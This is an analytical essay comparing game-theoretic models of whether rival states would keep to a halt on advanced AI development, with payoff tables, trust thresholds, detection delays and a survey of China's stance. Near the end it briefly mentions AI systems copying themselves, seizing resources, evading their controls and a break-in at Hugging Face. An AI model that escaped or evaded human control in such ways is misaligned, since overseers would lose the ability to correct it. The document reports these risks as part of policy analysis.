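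The five-year limit gives the new organisation time to learn from the halt before it sets the conditions, but it also gives everyone a date to prepare for. If an extension needs the members' agreement, a country that expects to win the next race can refuse and let the halt expire. That race might be fast. If computing power doubled every six months for five years, then by Gan's equations the 18-month transition would take about one month, much less than the notice period. Factories might never deliver that thousandfold increase, but a long halt with a fixed end still looks safe only if it also limits the supply of chips.

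### The alternative to an unstable halt

Schelling compared nuclear abolition with a fairly stable nuclear balance that had lasted for decades. Supporters of an AI halt compare it with something worse, a race to superintelligence. If superintelligence would be decisive, a race gives nobody a dependable deterrent, and each rival is already openly developing what critics of a halt fear a cheat would develop in secret. A halt could therefore be safer than a race even if each side worried that the others were cheating.

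In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. A mutual pause with continued safety research lowers it to 27% if it lasts 12 months and 7% if it lasts 24. These figures assume that whichever country finishes first can remove the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe is 99% with a race and 79% with a 24-month pause. The scenario starts from a 75% risk for a single country developing at full speed, so the results are no more reliable than that guess. They still suggest that a temporary halt can be worthwhile if countries use the time for safety research.

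A government must also consider that its rival might cheat. With Gan's payoffs and the cost of monitoring at the start of the pause, joining the pause is better than racing if the government thinks its rival is at least about 64% likely to comply.

A halt would also make a rival's training runs easier to interpret. Huge runs are routine in a race, so governments have to guess whether one signals a bid for dominance, but a secret run during a halt would be strong evidence of bad faith. That might deter a government from trying one, but it might also convince the government that discovered it to attack at once.

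A halt fares worst in the comparison if it collapses late, after its members have stockpiled chips for years. They would then be in the race they wanted to avoid, at several times the speed and with less trust in one another. They could reduce this danger by freezing the chip stock when they halt training. If the agreement then collapsed, and they had kept algorithms from improving much, the race would resume at roughly its old speed, and they would have the benefit of any safety research done during the halt.

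## Is restraint in each state's own interest?

Li Gan's model of a halt gives a country a payoff of 2.5 if both sides comply and 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, so inspectors have to prevent cheating. Katzke and Futerman would dispute the 3.2. They argue that racing to superintelligence is so dangerous, even for the winner, that a state would rather hold back as long as its rival does too. If they are right, neither government has much to gain by cheating, and the main obstacle to a halt is mistrust.

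### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman illustrate their argument with a small table of payoffs. For one of the two states, they are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

(The paper prints the 2 and the 0 the other way round. That would make holding back the better choice even against a racing rival, which contradicts the text.)

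Each state should do what it expects the other to do. If the other holds back, holding back gives it 10 rather than 2, and if the other races, racing gives it 1 rather than 0. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects of the other.

If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better if 10q > 1 + q, which means the state must see more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could work even if it is far from perfect.

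The result depends heavily on the lone racer's payoff. If that payoff is T instead of 2, the required probability is 1/(11 − T), which rises to one in six when T is 5 and one in two when T is 9. When T is 12, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then better even for a state that fully trusts its rival to hold back, since 12 beats 10, and it is also better if the rival races, since 1 beats 0.

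Katzke and Futerman give three reasons for a low payoff. A race could start a war. A race could also end with nobody in control of the system. They think this is especially likely if superintelligence is decisive, because a decisive lead requires AI to improve very fast and methods of control might not keep up. Finally, whoever controlled the system would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens too, so an American victory might end American democracy.

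They take no position on how likely a loss of control is, but their numbers fit a very high risk. Suppose security and a safe victory are each worth 10, and defeat and disaster are each worth 0. If racing ends in disaster 80% of the time, a lone racer who would otherwise certainly win gets 2, and two evenly matched racers get 1 each, exactly as in the table. If the risk of disaster is d, the required probability that the rival holds back is (1 − d)/(1 + d). That is one-third at a 50% risk and about 82% at a 10% risk, and the higher figure would require quite good verification.

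This calculation also treats victory as worth no more than security. Katzke and Futerman assume that states want to survive, not expand. If a government valued a safe victory at 15, it would be in a prisoner's dilemma whenever it thought the risk of disaster was below one-third.

One of their examples shows how a state that fears extinction might still race. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if America doesn't. If American officials consider Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control, they will go ahead. They would hold back only if inspections or some other assurance brought the chance of China building it below 10%.

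### What racing gains and what it costs

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives a general rule for telling the two games apart. Each of two countries chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. One country always reaches AGI first and gains A, while the other gains B from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, they have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the harm from accidents, misuse or war.

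If its rival holds back, a country can raise its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x by accelerating. This gain is worth G = (0.5 − x)(A − B). If G is greater than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If G is less than c, mutual restraint is stable, and a country should hold back when it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is greater than G/c. Katzke and Futerman's table corresponds to G = 1 and c = 9.

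For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, then G is 2. If each country would lose 100 in a catastrophe, restraint becomes possible once acceleration adds more than two percentage points to the risk. If each would lose only 10, acceleration has to add more than 20 points.

The report also considers countries that choose again each round until AGI arrives. In that case, their earnings before AGI matter too. Suppose G exceeds c by 1, so a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is still stable when a country earns at least 0.11 more per round from mutual restraint than from racing alone. If the chance is 50%, the difference must be at least 1. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain when AGI seems far away. AI companies probably earn more by racing, though, which makes the condition harder to meet. Countries can also deter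 breaches by threatening to race forever after one, but only if they can detect it.

Root is less hopeful about repeated play. In his basic game, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds risks that accumulate over time, but that cooperation supports nonproliferation, which demands less of states than a halt.

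### If the rival is already racing

In the RAND model, a country that faces a racing rival incurs c whatever it does, so it always gains by racing too. David Tan makes this point central to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. He assumes that a race is already under way and that the loser gets almost nothing. A catastrophe would hit both states equally, so the harm cancels out when either decides whether to wait. He calls the result a "suicide region", in which states deploy AGI even though they expect it to do more harm than good. A worse catastrophe makes this region larger, because it adds to the harm without giving either state a reason to stop.

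An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies the idea to Washington and Beijing. According to the article, nobody would build an ordinary product with a 50% chance of exploding, but a state might accept that risk with AGI as a "cost of doing business" because the alternative is certain defeat and the loss of its sovereignty.

Tan proposes two remedies. The first is to make whoever deploys an unsafe AGI liable for at least twice the damage that each player would suffer. This might restrain a company, but it is hard to see who would collect from a superpower. The second is to share the prize, so that losing is less frightening. In RAND's terms, this raises B and reduces G. Tan expects smaller disasters to change little, because they leave the winner's prize intact.

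The cancellation holds only if one racer is as dangerous as two. Suppose a single project has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, but two projects that are cutting corners to beat each other have a 50% chance. Joining the race then adds 30 percentage points of risk. If a catastrophe is a loss of 100 and G is 2, the second country should stay out even though its rival is racing. Abraham and colleagues mention this possibility among the limits of their model.

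The pessimistic view also treats defeat as about as bad as catastrophe. During the Second World War, the physicist Arthur Compton thought it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman call this an extreme position and don't rely on it. But most citizens of a defeated country would still be alive, and they might well agree with Compton. Their leaders, who could expect to lose power and perhaps their lives, have more reason to see defeat as equivalent to extinction.

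### When catastrophe is worse than defeat

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) build this difference into their model. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat in a winner-takes-all race is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C, where C can be any size. A state can pause to make its AI as safe as possible, or it can race, in which case its victory has a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers.

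Their formulas give two thresholds for C. Above the lower one, a state will pause if its rival pauses. Above the higher one, it will pause even if its rival races. For two evenly matched states, the thresholds are:

| Assumption | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, but with more uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence | 0.8 | 2.2 |
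| The loser still gets 30% of the winner's payoff | 0.8 | 5.9 |

If C is below the lower threshold, both states race and the pessimists are right. If C is between the thresholds, the states are in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. If C is above the higher threshold, neither state needs to trust the other. In the first row, catastrophe has to be worse than defeat by at least 1.6 times the difference between defeat and victory. Anyone who takes extinction seriously would probably accept that, but a general who thinks defeat would end the nation might not.

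The two states' incentives differ when one has a clear lead. If the leader would win 90% of the time when both follow the same policy, it will pause even if its rival races once C reaches about 1. The trailing state won't pause until C reaches about 3.7, because the leader's pause is its best chance to overtake. Between those values, the leader pauses and the other state races. An American pause could therefore fail even if both governments agreed about the danger.

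A mutual pause is worth much less here than in Katzke and Futerman's table, because someone still eventually builds superintelligence safely and wins. Two equal rivals can therefore each expect only 0.5. In the RAND model, too, one country always reaches AGI first. Katzke and Futerman give mutual restraint the full 10 because nobody ends up at anyone's mercy. Whether the parties keep to a halt therefore depends partly on what they expect to follow it. A halt that leads to a shared project should be easier for them to accept than one that only postpones the race.

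Anthony Aguirre and one of his co-authors on the paper work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. The paper argues that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI, and cites open letters, opinion polls and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. Most of this evidence concerns scientists, voters and officials who rank well below heads of government. President Trump's response to calls for restraint in September 2026 suggests that heads of government can be much slower to change their minds.

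### How quickly a rival would notice

The models above mostly concern whether a state would want to hold back. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) also ask how soon one side would discover that the other had not held back. They model two profit-seeking companies and suggest that the results might apply to the United States and China.

Each company chooses how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety advances on its own at a fraction v of full speed. Whenever the most advanced AI is ahead of safety, a disaster may end both companies' profits. A company's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. What happens depends on the yearly risk of disaster in a race:

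- **Below (1 − v)(α − β):** they can't sustain a safe pace, because racing pays both of them better.
- **Between that and (1 − v)α:** racing and pacing are both stable, as in a trust dilemma.
- **Above (1 − v)α:** pacing is stable, and constant racing isn't.

In one of the paper's examples, α is 20% a year, β is 10% a year and v is one half, if the unit of time is taken to be a decade. The cutoffs are then yearly risks of 5% and 10%. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because companies that keep pace with it give up less growth.

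In the middle range, pacing can depend on each company's threat to race if the other does. The threat is weaker if a company can hide its progress, because it can then cheat and build a lead before its rival responds. In the example, if the yearly risk is a constant 6%, pacing can hold as long as the rival finds out within about 10 months. At 8%, the limit is about three and a half years. Above 10%, pacing holds however long detection takes, since each company would rather keep to the safe pace anyway. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for outside evaluators who report on AI systems before their release.

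In the model, restraint is also easier to start early. If AI is already far ahead of safety, a pause means a long wait with the danger still present, and a leading company may prefer to keep racing.

These companies lose only their profits in a disaster. A government would have more reason than they do to hold back if it cared about its citizens' lives, and more reason to race if it feared conquest.

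| Model | Value of winning | Danger of racing | Detection | Condition for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | A lone racer gets 2, against 10 for mutual restraint | Very high for every racer | Can be far from perfect | Each thinks the other more than one-ninth likely to hold back |
| Abraham and colleagues | A − B | A cost c to both if either accelerates | Needed to punish a breach | c > (0.5 − x)(A − B), plus enough trust |
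| Root | May include "wonder weapons" | Accumulates over time | Not one of the added factors | Accumulated risks become large enough |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Almost everything | Cancels out | Slows the early race, but not the final sprint | Heavy liability or a shared prize |
| Roussel and colleagues | Anything from nothing to everything | 15% if the winner raced | Not modelled | C above a threshold, plus trust if C is in the middle range |
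| Fudenberg and Koh | Profits that grow with a company's lead | Grows as AI outruns safety | Immediate, or after a fixed delay | Risk of at least (1 − v)(α − β), and quick enough detection |

### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

Official Chinese plans are mostly about using AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that China may be concentrating on spreading AI through its economy, while the United States concentrates on the most advanced models.

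China's government has also acknowledged the danger of losing control of AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called on developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control, and Xi Jinping made the same point in September 2026. A framework published by a national standards committee in September 2024 warned that future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself and compete with humans for control.

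Some leading Chinese scientists want firm limits. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and other Chinese researchers signed a statement on red lines for AI with Western colleagues such as Yoshua Bengio. One red line was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, which would rule out an unauthorised intelligence explosion.

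Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company's goal is AGI. Roussel and colleagues report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment, and that the American Enterprise Institute used it to argue against an American pause. A company's roadmap doesn't prove that its government is racing, but American officials could easily see Alibaba as an arm of a rival state, as Chinese analysts saw AlphaGo.

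China's public conduct fits a country that expects to do well as a close follower. In RAND's terms, its leaders may think B is nearly as large as A, in which case racing gains them little. They may also doubt that superintelligence is near, or lack the chips to compete for it. As AI improves, a government that fears losing control should become more cautious, but one that had merely doubted the technology might start to race. Public statements can't show which explanation is right or rule out a secret project, because a country that was behind would have reason to call for restraint whatever it was planning.

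China may also distrust the United States. An American official who looks at China's record could reasonably put the chance of Chinese restraint well above one in nine, but a Chinese official who looks at American policy might put the chance of American restraint below that. By Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, China should then race unless it expects the American projects to fail or thinks it can catch up later.

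### The number that matters most

In most of these models, the result depends chiefly on how much danger racing adds compared with what it gains. The RAND formula shows how far reasonable guesses can differ. With G at 2, as before, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least this likely to do the same:

| Risk of catastrophe added by racing | If a catastrophe costs 10 | If a catastrophe costs 100 |
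|---|---|---|
| 5% | Never hold back | 40% |
| 15% | Never hold back | 13% |
| 50% | 40% | 4% |

The added risk matters more than the other quantities because opinions about it vary widely. Roussel and colleagues use 15%, Katzke and Futerman's payoffs fit a risk of 80%, and some engineers consider the danger negligible. But the risk gives a country a reason to hold back only if the country's own choice affects it. A government that is certain its rival will race, and thinks a second racer adds no danger, has no such reason, however high the risk is.

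Nobody can measure this risk directly, because no one has built a superintelligence. Surveys record only researchers' beliefs, which differ greatly. How bad a catastrophe would be compared with defeat is a value judgement that no experiment can settle. Researchers can measure narrower things, such as how often current AI systems break the rules they are given, or whether methods of control still work as the systems become more capable. The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence that control can fail, but it doesn't show how likely a superintelligence would be to escape control.

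Such evidence restrains a government only if its leaders believe it, and in a trust dilemma they also need to know that their rival believes it. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress both common knowledge of the risks and verification. If an American laboratory reported that its newest model had evaded its controls, Chinese officials might suspect a trick to slow them down. They would have less reason to suspect this if their own scientists could repeat the test.
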